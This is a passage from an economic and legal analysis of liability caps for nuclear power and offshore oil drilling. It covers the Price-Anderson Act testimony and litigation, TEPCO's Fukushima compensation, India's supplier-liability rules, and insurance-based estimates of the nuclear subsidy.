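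The worked example also assumes that every accident does the same harm, but real catastrophes vary widely. Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that the largest North American oil spill, in California in 1910, released 9 million barrels, against 4.9 million from Deepwater Horizon and 3.3 million from the next largest. Suppose nine accidents in ten do $1 billion of harm and the tenth does $91 billion. The average is still $10 billion, but under a $10 billion cap the company pays an average of only $1.9 billion per accident, so it skips the precaution. It would take the precaution only if the cap exceeded $31 billion. A cap that is high relative to the average harm can therefore still remove most of the incentive for precaution if rare disasters account for most of the harm.

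Other omissions make caps look more harmful than they are. An accident may destroy the company's own property. If the plant in the worked example is worth $3.5 billion, a company with a $1 billion cap stands to lose $4.5 billion, so it takes the precaution. It still gains nothing from a measure that protects only the neighbors. The company may also doubt that the cap will hold. If it thinks it has more than a one in three chance of having to pay the full $10 billion, it takes the precaution, provided it has enough money to pay.

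## Testimony and court findings on whether the caps were needed

In the economic models, a company stays out of a dangerous business if it expects to pay more in damages than it earns. Company executives have told Congress that they were in this position and could not build reactors or drill in deep water without a limit on their liability. Most were asking for a cap or defending one at the time, so it matters what each witness stood to gain.

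### The reactor makers

Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's nuclear business, warned Congress in 1954 that an accident could do more damage than any company or insurer could pay for, according to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history written for the NRC. He proposed that companies buy whatever insurance they could get and that the government cover losses above it.

By the hearings of 1956 and 1957, the warnings had become threats to halt projects. Charles Weaver of Westinghouse said his company could not go ahead with a test reactor in Pennsylvania without financial protection. McCune said he would recommend halting work on the Dresden plant in Illinois if Congress ended its session without passing a law. The federal judge in *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* later quoted both men at length (McMillan, 1977).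 In March 1957, McCune added that all of General Electric's civilian reactor contracts let it stop work if it could not get liability protection.

Both companies wanted to sell reactors, and they lost nothing by threatening to stop. The contract terms are somewhat better evidence, because a customer who accepted such a term risked being left with a half-built plant. But customers who expected Congress to act would have accepted it readily.

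One witness, Hudson Searing, president of the New York utility Consolidated Edison, changed his position. In 1955 he said that the lack of insurance would not hold up his company's reactor, though it might deter smaller companies. In March 1956, about two weeks after a congressman introduced the first indemnity bill, he said that Consolidated Edison would build the reactor but not load the fuel until somebody solved the insurance problem. He may have asked for more because Congress was now offering it. But he had also said in 1955 that he expected insurers to find a solution within three or four years, and by 1956 he could see how little they would offer.

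The bill died in July 1956. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), then reported that industry representatives had assured him the delay would not impede their reactor programs. But the companies expected the bill to pass the following year, and Strauss told President Eisenhower that they were investing on that expectation. The delay therefore showed that they could wait for a cap, but not that they would build without one.

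The AEC supported legislation but had little evidence of its own. Its staff advised that the decision should depend on whether companies would proceed without government cover, and they had to rely on the companies to tell them that. According to AEC minutes, its general counsel explained that the staff had drafted a bill on the assumption that the commissioners thought extra protection necessary. The agency also had a duty to promote nuclear power. A panel appointed by the congressional committee was more skeptical. It concluded in January 1956 that a lack of insurance could not stop any substantial project for at least two or three years, and called a federal insurance program a last resort.

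### The insurers and the accident estimates

Insurers first thought they could offer about $25 million of liability cover for each plant. By May 1956 they had organized three pools that together could offer $60 million to $65 million. No other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million.

The insurers' evidence is more persuasive than the reactor makers', because insurers had no obvious reason to turn away good business. They did have an interest in the form of the law, and opposed a plan for the government to reinsure them, preferring that it indemnify reactor owners directly. But their refusal to offer more coverage shows mainly that they could not judge the risk, and doesn't show that the risk was large.

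The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could not reliably estimate the damage from a reactor accident either. In June 1956 it told Congress that the worst accident at a reactor producing 200,000 kilowatts of electricity might do up to $900 million of property damage. Nine months later it published WASH-740, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study of a reactor of about that size some thirty miles from a large city. WASH-740 estimated that if half the radioactive material escaped in bad weather, the accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of property damage. The $560 million that Congress was about to make available would have covered 8 percent of that property damage, without counting deaths and injuries.

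The few experts willing to estimate the chance of a major release put it between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per reactor per year. According to the study, these figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact". Even if every such accident did $7 billion of damage, the average cost would be between $7 and $70,000 a year for each reactor. On those figures, the expected damages were too small to keep anyone out of the industry. Companies were frightened because a claim could bankrupt them and no one could show how remote that possibility was.

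### Whether companies needed a cap or only protection

The AEC's own bill would have protected companies without limiting what victims could recover, because the government would have paid all damages above the private insurance. This would have fully met McCune's 1954 request. The AEC staff argued that any ceiling would be arbitrary and might leave the public without enough compensation.

Senator Clinton Anderson wanted a ceiling because he doubted that Congress would pass "a blank check". James Ramey, the committee's staff director, suggested $500 million for the government's share because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars. The AEC gave way because it thought a quick law mattered more than the details. So the reactor makers' 1956 testimony, even if true, shows only that they needed somebody else to bear the largest losses. Congress left part of those losses with the victims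 to protect the federal budget.

Congress also considered having the government build reactors itself. Representative Chet Holifield, a Democrat from California, and Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee sponsored a bill directing the AEC to build and run several prototypes. They argued that the United States was falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. The Senate passed the bill in July 1956, but the House sent it back to committee by 203 votes to 191, and the Democratic leadership then let the indemnity bill lapse.

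Holifield wanted the government's reactors on isolated sites until people knew more about the danger. He took the refusal of "hardheaded insurance companies" to offer full cover as a sign that private reactors near cities were a gamble with lives. Government reactors would not have been cheap, and taxpayers would have borne both the construction cost and the accident risk. Still, the close vote is a reminder that the claim that the caps were needed is about private reactors. Without Price-Anderson, the country might well have had nuclear power anyway, though probably less of it or in different places.

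### The Carolina case

The claim that the caps were needed came before a court in the 1970s. A group of residents, an environmental organization and a labor union sued over two plants that Duke Power was building near Charlotte, North Carolina, and asked the court to declare the $560 million cap unconstitutional. Judge McMillan held a four-day hearing in September and October 1976. Most of the evidence concerned how likely a serious accident was and how much harm it would do.

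The evidence on whether the plants depended on the Act was largely what companies had told Congress. The residents themselves put the statements of 1956 and 1957 into the record. McMillan added testimony from 1975, when Congress was considering renewing the law. By then the most definite refusals came from suppliers. Ingersoll-Rand said that without a limit it would have to stop supplying key components. Fred R. Rippy, Inc., which made very small parts for a reactor manufacturer, said it would probably not bid for the work.

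A supplier's position differs from a utility's because the supplier earns little from each part but could, without the Act, face claims as large as those against the plant's owner. A small supplier can lose no more than it owns, but if nuclear work is a tiny part of its sales, that work may not be worth even a slight risk of losing the whole company. The suppliers were also lobbying for renewal of the Act, and some could have been replaced.

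The utilities were less definite. An industry association acknowledged in 1975 that some had said they would keep ordering reactors without the Act if they could raise the money. Duke told Congress that renewal was necessary "because of risks as perceived by others", meaning its suppliers and investors. One major supplier wanted a contract that would let it cancel if the Act lapsed, with Duke paying its costs and a profit. At the 1976 hearing, a lawyer asked W. S. Lee, a Duke vice president, whether Duke would go ahead without the Act. Lee answered, "We would attempt to," but added that he would first have to see how many suppliers disappeared.

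McMillan found a "substantial likelihood" that Duke could not finish and run its plants without the Act. This seems plausible for plants a utility had not yet ordered, but less so for the McGuire plant, which was nearing completion at a reported cost of about a billion dollars. A company that has spent that much has a strong reason to find another way to finish.

In the same ruling, McMillan called the cap unnecessary. He thought Congress could have protected the industry by making all reactor owners contribute to a pool, or by paying victims from the Treasury. He wrote that without the Act there would have been either no nuclear plants or some other security for the residents' losses. His finding therefore concerned the protection the Act gave companies, and he expressly rejected the idea that this protection required leaving victims uncompensated.

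McMillan also found that the Act "tends to encourage irresponsibility" about safety. He reasoned that a low limit on what a company owes the public weakens its motive to protect them, and objected that the limit applied even to willful conduct and gross negligence. He accepted that a meltdown would be a devastating financial blow to a utility as large as Duke. But his argument, like the economic models, rests on incentives. He named no precaution that Duke or any other owner had skipped because of the cap, and after touring the plant he praised the company's competence and discipline.

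### Why the necessity finding mattered in court

To sue in federal court, a person must have standing, which roughly means an injury that the defendant's challenged conduct caused and that the court could relieve. No accident had happened, so the residents relied partly on the ordinary effects of a working plant, such as warmer lake water and small releases of radiation. The liability cap did not directly cause these effects, so the residents could connect them to the Act only by showing that the plants would not exist without it.

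In the U.S. Supreme Court argument in *Duke Power Company v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), the two sides reversed their usual positions on whether the industry needed Price-Anderson. Duke had told Congress that it needed the Act, but according to the transcript, its lawyer denied that the Act was the cause of the plants. If any law was, he said, it was the 1954 Act that opened the industry to private companies. William Schultz, who represented residents opposed to nuclear power, made the industry's argument, telling the justices, "If we did not have limitation of liability, we would not have nuclear power."

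When the justices pressed him, Schultz narrowed his argument, saying that companies needed some protection from enormous claims but that Congress could have provided it differently. He suggested that the government pay for all the damage, or that each company owning reactors pay $50 million or $100 million after a disaster. Ten years later Congress adopted something close to the second idea when it set the maximum retrospective premium at $63 million per reactor. Owners kept running their reactors under a cap many times higher than $560 million, but they had already built them, so this does not show that they would have entered the industry on the same terms.

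The Supreme Court reversed McMillan's ruling in June 1978 and upheld the cap. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the majority, accepted the "but for" finding and agreed that the residents had standing. He left the weighing of testimony mainly to the trial judge. The defendants had also argued that, without Price-Anderson, the government would have built reactors itself and caused the same injuries. Burger called this speculation and said it did not matter, because private companies were operating the plants. The Court therefore never decided whether the country would have had nuclear power without a cap.

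Burger also wrote that the record "fully supports the need" for a limit to encourage private companies. At that stage, the residents objected to the figure of $560 million, not to the need for a limit. The Court did not have to decide whether Congress was right. It treated the Act as ordinary economic regulation, which a court upholds unless the legislature acted arbitrarily or irrationally, so a law can pass that test even if a better-informed Congress would have found it unnecessary.

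Three justices agreed only with the result. Justice Stevens thought the "string of contingencies" linking the Act to the residents' injuries was too delicate to support a lawsuit. Environmental Law Reporter's *Judges as Statesmen* (1978) pointed out that the trial court had established the link by quoting industry representatives' statements to Congress. The court's finding that private reactors depended on the Act therefore rests mostly on testimony that companies gave when they wanted the law.

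### The Court's two answers on safety

Burger gave two reasons for rejecting the finding that the cap encouraged irresponsibility. The cap did not change the government's detailed review of each application to build or run a reactor, and in an accident the utility itself would suffer "perhaps the largest damages", possibly including bankruptcy. The following year, the accident at Three Mile Island brought the plant's owners close to bankruptcy.

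The licensing argument covers only the precautions that a regulator requires. The utility's own losses give it a reason to prevent a meltdown but not to limit harm outside the plant, and a supplier has no plant to lose. McMillan had already accepted that utilities had much to lose, but he and Burger disagreed about how much difference the cap still made, and neither had any measurement of it.

### The oil cap in 2010

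After Deepwater Horizon, some members of Congress proposed raising the $75 million limit on damages from offshore spills to $10 billion, and others wanted to remove it. Insurers said they could not supply anywhere near $10 billion of cover for one company. Smaller drilling companies said they could not operate without insurance, so a much higher limit would leave deepwater drilling to the largest oil companies.

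The smaller companies were defending their own business, but their prediction was reasonable. It supports a much narrower claim of need than the one made for the nuclear cap, because the largest oil companies could pay for most spills from their own assets. Viscusi and Zeckhauser wanted to limit deepwater drilling to companies that could pay for a very large spill, so they would have seen the departure of some drillers as a benefit.

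The industry's history also casts doubt on the claim that companies would not drill if they faced unlimited liability. Since 1990, companies had owed the full cost of cleaning up any spill and could lose the cap on damages by breaking a safety rule, yet small companies still drilled. Some may have done so because bankruptcy would limit their losses, but that does little to justify keeping the cap.

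Michael Greenstone, an economist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, testified to Congress that nobody could tell how much a higher cap would reduce oil production without data from the companies. If a well has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a spill that does $5 billion of damage, removing a $75 million cap adds about $5 million a year to the company's expected costs. A well producing 10,000 barrels a day, at $75 a barrel, brings in about $270 million a year, so its owner would probably keep drilling, but the owner of a well that barely breaks even would not. To estimate the total effect, Congress would have needed the costs, risks and expected output of planned wells, and the companies had no reason to volunteer figures that might weaken their case.

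### Whether needing a subsidy justifies one

If the executives were right in 1957 that no private company would build a reactor without help, the best reason for giving it was that the need would be temporary. Philip Sporn, the president of a large electric utility, told Congress in 1956 that companies could learn how dangerous reactors were only by running them, but could not run them without protection. Economists call this the infant-industry argument. It holds that temporary help lets a new industry gain the experience it needs to survive on its own, and that other companies will benefit from what the first ones learn.

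The Environmental Law Reporter noted that Congress hoped in 1957 that the nuclear industry would need the cap for only ten years. Congress then extended the law in 1966 and 1975. Federal indemnity for large reactors ended in 1982, but the cap remained. Insurers had expected to offer more cover as they gained experience, and they now offer $500 million for each site instead of $60 million. But $60 million in 1957 was worth about $540 million in 2019 prices, so cover per site has not grown after inflation. The industry's need for the same protection after almost seventy years is poor evidence for the infant-industry argument, unless the industry needs protection from the size of the possible loss, which experience may never reduce.

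Anthony Heyes, an economist who has studied the value of the nuclear subsidy, objects to the reasoning behind the claim that the caps were needed. He argues that an industry's need for a subsidy does not justify giving it one, because a business that cannot pay for the harm it may do may not be worth having. Nuclear power's defenders can reply that reactors avoid air pollution and carbon dioxide. That is a serious argument, but it would equally support a direct payment for clean electricity, which would not reduce what accident victims can recover.

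The debate over renewal between 2021 and 2024 concerned only future reactors, since existing ones would have kept their coverage. The industry again said that investors and suppliers would not commit to new plants without that coverage. This may be truest of new reactor designs, which have no operating record and often come from young companies without a large utility's assets. The infant-industry argument applies to them almost as it did to the first reactors. Congress's forty-year extension of the law fits that argument badly, because a temporary measure should be reviewed while the industry is young enough that its need for protection could still change.

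## Countries with different nuclear liability rules

In 1956 General Electric and Westinghouse warned Congress that they would stop work on reactors unless they got protection from liability. Within fifteen years both had sold reactors in Japan, where an owner's liability has no limit. Private companies have also run reactors under unlimited liability in Germany. Both countries therefore offer a test of the claim that private companies need a liability cap to take part in nuclear power. Japan has since had a severe accident, at Fukushima, of the kind that liability is supposed to discourage.

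### Unlimited liability in Japan and Germany

Japan adopted unlimited liability in 1961, before it had a commercial reactor. Its compensation act makes the operator strictly liable for all damage, except after an insurrection or a "grave natural disaster of an exceptional character". Victims cannot sue anyone else, so suppliers are protected, as they are in the United States. Private utilities then built most of the 54 reactors that Japan had in early 2011. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), one of these utilities, opened the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi, a General Electric design, in 1971.

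Private companies in Japan built reactors without a liability cap, which disproves the necessity claim if it means that they never would, but Japanese utilities had other help. They were regional monopolies that could pass most costs on to customers. The law required them to carry only limited cover, which had reached ¥120 billion (about $1.5 billion) per site by 2011. Private insurers would not cover earthquakes and tsunamis, so the government did, for a fee. If damages exceeded the required cover, the act required the government to give the operator the help it needed to pay victims, subject to parliament's approval, so a bank lending to a utility could reasonably expect the government to rescue it.

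A 1959 West German law capped nuclear liability at 500 million marks. The cap was later raised to 1 billion, and parliament abolished it in 1985. By then, utilities had already started building every power reactor that the country would ever finish. They completed several after 1985 and ran them for decades, until the last three closed in 2023. German experience therefore shows that owners will keep running existing reactors without a cap, but not whether they would order new ones.

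From 2002, Germany also required financial security of €2.5 billion per plant. Insurers provided about a tenth of that, and the big utilities agreed to cover the rest for one another. The federal government guaranteed the same €2.5 billion in case that money was unavailable. German law still capped liability at that sum for accidents caused by an exceptional natural disaster, so an operator might not have faced unlimited liability for an accident like Fukushima.

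### What TEPCO knew about tsunamis

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the electricity grid. Diesel generators supplied power for about forty minutes, until a tsunami about 14 meters (45 feet) high flooded many of them. The plant's damaged buildings stood only 10 meters above the sea. Cooling failed, and the fuel in three reactors melted.

A government panel warned in 2002 that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's east coast. It put the chance at about 20 percent in thirty years. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers applied this forecast to the Fukushima Daiichi plant and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 meters. A seawall would have taken about four years to build and cost tens of billions of yen. TEPCO's executives doubted the forecast, asked a society of civil engineers to study the method, and did nothing in the meantime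 to protect the plant against such a wave. TEPCO told its regulator about the calculation four days before the accident in March 2011.

### Who paid for the accident

Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from the Fukushima accident at more than $200 billion. That figure includes costs that TEPCO does not owe to victims, such as replacing the electricity from reactors that Japan shut down. In March 2026, TEPCO estimated that it would have to pay ¥13.8 trillion in compensation, or about $95 billion at mid-2025 exchange rates. That estimate has risen with almost every revision, partly because courts awarded some evacuees more for distress than official guidelines provided, so the government widened the guidelines in 2022. TEPCO then paid another ¥348 billion to about 1.4 million people.

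By March 2026 TEPCO had paid ¥11.68 trillion in compensation, of which the state had advanced ¥11.50 trillion, or 98 percent. These figures are from Japan's Board of Audit, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). The required cover of ¥120 billion was about 1 percent of the payments.

The government gives special bonds to a public corporation that it set up after the accident. The corporation cashes them as TEPCO needs money, and repays the government from several sources:

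- Every nuclear operator makes a yearly contribution. The total is ¥194.6 billion, of which TEPCO pays ¥67.5 billion.
- TEPCO makes an extra contribution that varies with its finances. It was nothing for fiscal 2022, ¥230 billion for 2023 and ¥40 billion for 2025.
- The state provides money for storing contaminated soil.
- The corporation is supposed to sell its TEPCO shares one day for a profit of ¥4 trillion. It has not sold any.

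The government will recover its money in fiscal 2050 if everything goes to plan, but not until 2065 if TEPCO's extra contribution and share price stay at their recent levels. Across the Board of Audit's scenarios, TEPCO contributes between 29 and 43 percent of the ¥15.4 trillion to be recovered. Other utilities contribute much of the rest, though they had no part in the accident. Taxpayers also pay the interest on the government's borrowing, which would be about ¥100 billion a year at March 2026 rates.

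Unlimited liability cost TEPCO, which had 17 reactors, more than American law would have. An American company with that many reactors would owe at most about $8.5 billion in retrospective premiums for an accident involving three of them. TEPCO's contributions total between $31 billion and $46 billion, although it has decades to pay. It must also dismantle the plant, as an American owner would have to.

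The state kept TEPCO in business because victims needed someone to pay them and Tokyo needed electricity. In return for help, TEPCO agreed in May 2011 not to cap compensation, to cut its costs and to cooperate with an investigation of its management. In 2012 the government put in ¥1 trillion and took a majority of the votes. According to USALI's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, the company would probably have gone bankrupt without this support. TEPCO is still financially weak. Its *2025年度決算について* (2026) reports a net loss of ¥454 billion in the year to March 2026, mainly because it recorded ¥914 billion of disaster losses.

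Shareholders lost most of their money, but they could have lost all of it in a bankruptcy. The shares traded above ¥2,000 just before the accident and averaged ¥615 in fiscal 2025.

### A judgment-proof operator

TEPCO was one of the largest electric utilities in the world, but it was judgment-proof because its net assets in March 2010 were about ¥2.5 trillion, less than a fifth of the compensation it now expects to pay. The prospect of a rescue may have further reduced what it stood to lose.

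As a rough illustration, suppose that a seawall would have cost ¥50 billion and would certainly have prevented the disaster. A company that had to pay the full ¥13.8 trillion should have built it if the chance of such a tsunami during the plant's remaining life was above about 0.4 percent, while a company that could lose only ¥2.5 trillion needed a chance above 2 percent. If one in ten of the earthquakes in the 2002 forecast would have flooded the plant, the chance over thirty years was 2 percent. The wall would then have been clearly worth building for society, but TEPCO's shareholders would have only about broken even on it.

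That is probably not the main explanation, although it fits the economic models well. TEPCO also left out much cheaper measures, such as watertight doors and generators on higher ground, which were worth the money even to a company with only ¥2.5 trillion to lose. Its executives seem not to have believed the forecast. They might have examined it more carefully if more of the company's money had been at stake, but no evidence settles this. Fukushima shows that unlimited liability does not guarantee precaution or payment, but a cap might still have done harm.

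### The lawsuits against TEPCO's executives

If a company cannot pay, the law might instead make the people who run it personally liable. Forty-eight shareholders sued TEPCO's former leaders on the company's behalf, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13.32 trillion, then about $97 billion (Fortune, 2022). About ¥4.6 trillion was for decontamination and similar measures, ¥1.6 trillion was for dismantling the plant, and most of the rest was for compensating victims. The court held that the four should have foreseen the danger and acted.

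No individual could pay more than a tiny part of such a sum, so the executives were far more judgment-proof than TEPCO. The threat of personal ruin might still have made them careful, since a manager may care more about losing a house than about shareholders' losses.

In June 2025, the Tokyo High Court reversed the ruling and removed that threat, at least for now. It found that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) quotes the finding that the forecasts were not "pressing data" that required immediate action. The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court, which had upheld the criminal acquittals of two of the executives in March 2025.

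The executives' liability depended on what a reasonable manager would have believed about a rare event, but TEPCO's own liability is strict. In September 2026 a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO to pay about ¥90 million to some of the 221 evacuees who had asked for ¥2.9 billion. It rejected their claim against the government, holding that stricter regulation would have been unlikely to prevent the accident (张, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*). The Supreme Court had found the government not liable in similar cases in 2022.

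### India's law on suppliers

India's 2010 nuclear liability law tested a different part of the necessity claim. Parliament passed it while the 1984 Bhopal gas disaster was still a political issue. The law capped the operator's liability at ₹15 billion, then about $330 million, but section 17(b) let the operator recover what it had paid from a supplier whose equipment was defective or whose services were substandard. Most countries with nuclear power protect suppliers from such claims unless the supplier has accepted the liability in a contract.

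American companies such as Westinghouse opposed the rule, which National Herald's *Congress links SHANTI Bill to US nuclear liability push* describes as the principal obstacle to carrying out the 2008 nuclear agreement between India and the United States. No American company built a reactor in India while the rule was in force. Rules issued in 2011 limited a supplier's exposure to the operator's ₹15 billion or the contract's value, whichever was less, and the government later arranged an insurance pool. Neither measure was enough for suppliers, who also worried about another section of the law that left room for ordinary lawsuits.

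Other suppliers went ahead. The Russian state company Rosatom agreed in 2014 to supply two more reactors at Kudankulam, and Indian firms kept making parts for reactors of Indian design. Rosatom's decision is weak evidence about private firms, because a state company can accept a risk for diplomatic reasons. The American companies had other reasons to hesitate, including high prices and Westinghouse's bankruptcy in 2017. They also had a reason to hold out, since India might change the law.

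India's SHANTI Act, which became law in December 2025, replaced the 2010 act. An operator can now recover from a supplier only if a written contract provides for it or if someone intended to cause nuclear damage, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. Critics writing in The Wire called this change a free pass for suppliers of defective equipment. The operator's cap now depends on the size of the plant, and the central government is liable for compensation above the cap, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*.

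The change has not yet produced a private reactor. In July 2026 India's government told parliament that it had granted no private licenses because officials were still drafting the rules (webindia123, *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted*, 2026). On August 14 it published draft rules that would require operators to carry insurance or other financial security, and experts to review the liability limits every five years (The Pioneer, *DAE mandates insurance cover for nuclear operators*, 2026). In early September companies were still asking for changes. India's Supreme Court has also asked the government whether courts could award victims more than the cap allows, so companies cannot be sure whether courts would enforce it.

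If India imported many American reactors, it would still be hard to tell how much the change in supplier liability contributed. World Nuclear News' *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill* identifies two barriers, the liability rule for suppliers and a ban on private ownership of nuclear plants, and the SHANTI Act removed both at once. If few reactors follow, the reason may be cost, since CSIS's *Back in Play* reports that renewable power with storage is cheaper than new nuclear power in most cases.

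The experience of Japan and India suggests that protecting suppliers matters more than capping the operator's liability. General Electric and Westinghouse sold reactors in Japan, where the operator's liability was unlimited and suppliers had none, but did not build in India, where the operator's liability was capped and suppliers could be held liable. Similarly, in the American testimony of 1975, suppliers made more definite threats to leave than utilities did. A legislature could protect suppliers without limiting what victims can collect from the operator.

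### Ontario Hydro's safety spending

Canada's Nuclear Liability Act limited an operator's liability to C$75 million. In the 1990s the City of Toronto and others challenged the law in court, and the case produced some rare evidence about how a utility with a low cap made safety decisions. Ralph Winter, a University of Toronto economist who had written a report for the case with the law professor Michael Trebilcock, testified for the challengers. The economist Heyes quotes the testimony in the magazine Regulation (2002).

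Lawyers showed Winter a memo about Ontario Hydro, the utility that ran most of Canada's reactors. He said it supported his assumptions because it showed that the utility had discretion over safety despite being regulated, and that it considered the cost of extra safety and looked for alternatives to spending the money. This answers an argument the U.S. Supreme Court accepted in 1978, that licensing leaves a cap little room to affect safety. If a utility can choose among safety measures, its incentives can influence the choice.

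Under cross-examination, Winter said that an accident is more likely when operators are liable for only "a few cents in the dollar". He could not say how much more likely, and he did not think anyone could estimate it precisely. His conclusion came from economic theory, and the memo supported only the theory's assumptions. Any company watches its costs, with or without a cap, so the memo cannot show that Ontario Hydro would have spent more if its liability had been unlimited. The province also owned the utility, so under unlimited liability taxpayers might simply have paid for the damage. The court rejected the challenge in 1994.

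### Other differences between the countries

None of these countries differs from the others only in its cap:

| Country | Operator's liability | Suppliers | Main owners of reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Capped since 1957 | Protected | Private companies |
| Japan | Unlimited since 1961 | Protected | Private regional monopolies, with state help expected |
| Germany | Capped until 1985, then mostly unlimited | Protected | Utilities with private and public shareholders |
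| India | Capped since 2010 | Exposed from 2010 to 2025 | The state |
| Canada | Capped since the 1970s | Protected | Mostly provincial governments |

Accident rates are a misleading measure of how liability rules affect safety. By 2011 Japan, where liability is unlimited, had run reactors for a total of about 1,500 years and had three meltdowns, while the United States had run them for about 3,600 years and had one, at Three Mile Island. Japan's rate was about seven times higher, but one tsunami caused all three of its meltdowns, and the American coast has fewer places where that could happen. The two countries also regulated reactors differently. Arceneaux and colleagues report that Japan had no apparent regulatory guidance on tsunamis before the Fukushima accident and did not require plants to prepare for a complete loss of power. Many American reactors have the same type of containment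 as those at Fukushima but operated under stricter rules.

Comparing one country before and after a change in its law avoids some of these problems, but other events can still affect the result. Germany abolished its cap in 1985, and in the following years its utilities fitted reactors with filtered vents, which release pressure in an accident while trapping much of the radioactive material. The Chernobyl disaster may have prompted this rather than the change in law. It happened in 1986, and Germany's safety advisers recommended the vents that December. Sweden, which still had a cap, fitted them to all its reactors by 1989.

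Precaution also varied widely among companies under the same law. The Onagawa plant, owned by another private Japanese utility, was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and met a tsunami about as high. Its owner had the same unlimited liability and regulator as TEPCO. But it had built the plant almost 15 meters above the sea, partly because one of its engineers had insisted on preparing for very large tsunamis, and the reactors shut down safely.

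## Estimates of the nuclear subsidy from insurance premiums

Economists have tried to estimate directly what the American liability cap is worth to a reactor owner, because countries differ in too many other ways to infer a cap's value from their accident records. They estimate what the owner would have to pay each year to insure against damage above the cap, and count that sum as the subsidy.

### A subsidy without an accident

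Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. Nobody has to pay the $83.7 billion above today's cap, so the cap saves the industry an average of $837,000 a year on that reactor, even in years without an accident. Heyes, in Regulation in 2002, compared this to a government offering to pay for a driver's car insurance, which helps the driver with or without a crash.

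The industry has long denied that the cap is a subsidy. Marvin Fertel of its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, told the Senate in 2002 that the price of electricity already includes the cost of Price-Anderson coverage. The price does include the premiums owners pay, but they pay no premium for damage above the cap.

Geoffrey Rothwell, an economist who had helped produce the best-known estimate of the subsidy, wrote in 2002 that there had been "no direct subsidy", according to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. Bankruptcy limits what companies in other hazardous industries pay, and many nuclear companies are worth less than the Price-Anderson limit, so victims may collect more under the Act than under ordinary law. The estimates compare the Act with full insurance, so they include some protection that bankruptcy would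 give owners anyway.

Benjamin Zycher, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, made a different objection in *Is the Nuclear Liability Limit a Subsidy, or Not?* (The Hill, 2016). He argued that if owners had to compensate everyone in full, too many people and businesses would settle near reactors, just as generous disaster grants encourage building in hurricane zones. This might be a reason to have the subsidy, but it isn't evidence that there is none. The effect on where people settle is also probably small, since victims of any accident below the cap can already expect full payment. Zycher accepted that owners should bear substantial liability, because they can prevent much of the damage more cheaply than anyone else.

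### How to infer the price from premiums

Nobody sells insurance for damage above the cap, so its price has to be estimated indirectly. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, used the premiums that owners paid for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident. They fitted a curve to both to estimate the probability of accidents of every size between and beyond those two points.

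The curve they chose is called log-logistic. If q is the damage in millions of dollars, the yearly chance that an accident at one reactor does more than q is

1 / (1 + A·q^b)

The number A sets how common accidents are overall, and b sets how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. Earlier work on how accidents escalate through a series of independent failures had suggested this shape. Two unknown numbers require two facts. Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability*, a paper of 2000, give the two that they used for the United States:

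- The insurer expects to pay out an average of $280,000 a year per reactor on the first $160 million of damage.
- The chance of an accident that does at least $10 billion of damage is 8 in 10 million per reactor per year.

Once A and b are known, the curve gives the average yearly damage above any cap. Adding an allowance for the insurer's costs and profit turns this into a premium. Dubin and Rothwell put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, when the cap was $560 million, and at $22 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

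Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected a mistake in the 1990 paper in their comment on it, *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*. The insurers pay the first $160 million of damage from any accident, but Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that they paid only for accidents whose total damage was below $160 million. The same premium therefore covers more accidents than Dubin and Rothwell thought, so each accident must be less likely. The correction lowered the estimated subsidy to $13.3 million before the 1988 change and $2.3 million after it.

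According to *Is the Price-Anderson Act a Subsidy?*, a fact sheet from the advocacy group Safe Energy Communication Council, the federal Energy Information Administration had already relied on the mistaken figure in 1992, when it valued the subsidy to the whole industry at $3.05 billion a year. Winter had also cited the mistaken figure in the Canadian court case over Ontario's reactors.

### What the premiums can reveal

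Four years after correcting the estimate, Heyes warned readers against both versions. The method assumes that the insurer knows the real chance of each size of accident and has set the premium to match. Heyes thought no insurer knew this, and called the situation "symmetric ignorance". He did not believe his own figure was closer to the truth than the one it replaced.

Dubin and Rothwell reported in 1987 that reactor owners paid an average of about $800,000 a year in premiums, and that insurers returned part of the money ten years later if losses had been low. In 1983 the insurers refunded 37 percent of what they had collected in 1973. Even if 60 percent of the premium went on administration, the rest implied about a 0.9 percent yearly chance of a serious release at each reactor, at least thirty times the NRC's estimate. With 100 reactors, that would mean nearly one serious release a year.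 So either the insurance was very expensive to administer or the insurers overestimated the risk.

Recent premiums have the same problem. Owners paid an average of $1.5 million per site in 2025. If all of that went to pay for full losses of $500 million, each site would have such a loss about every 330 years, and the country, with more than fifty sites, would have one about every six years, but it has never had one.

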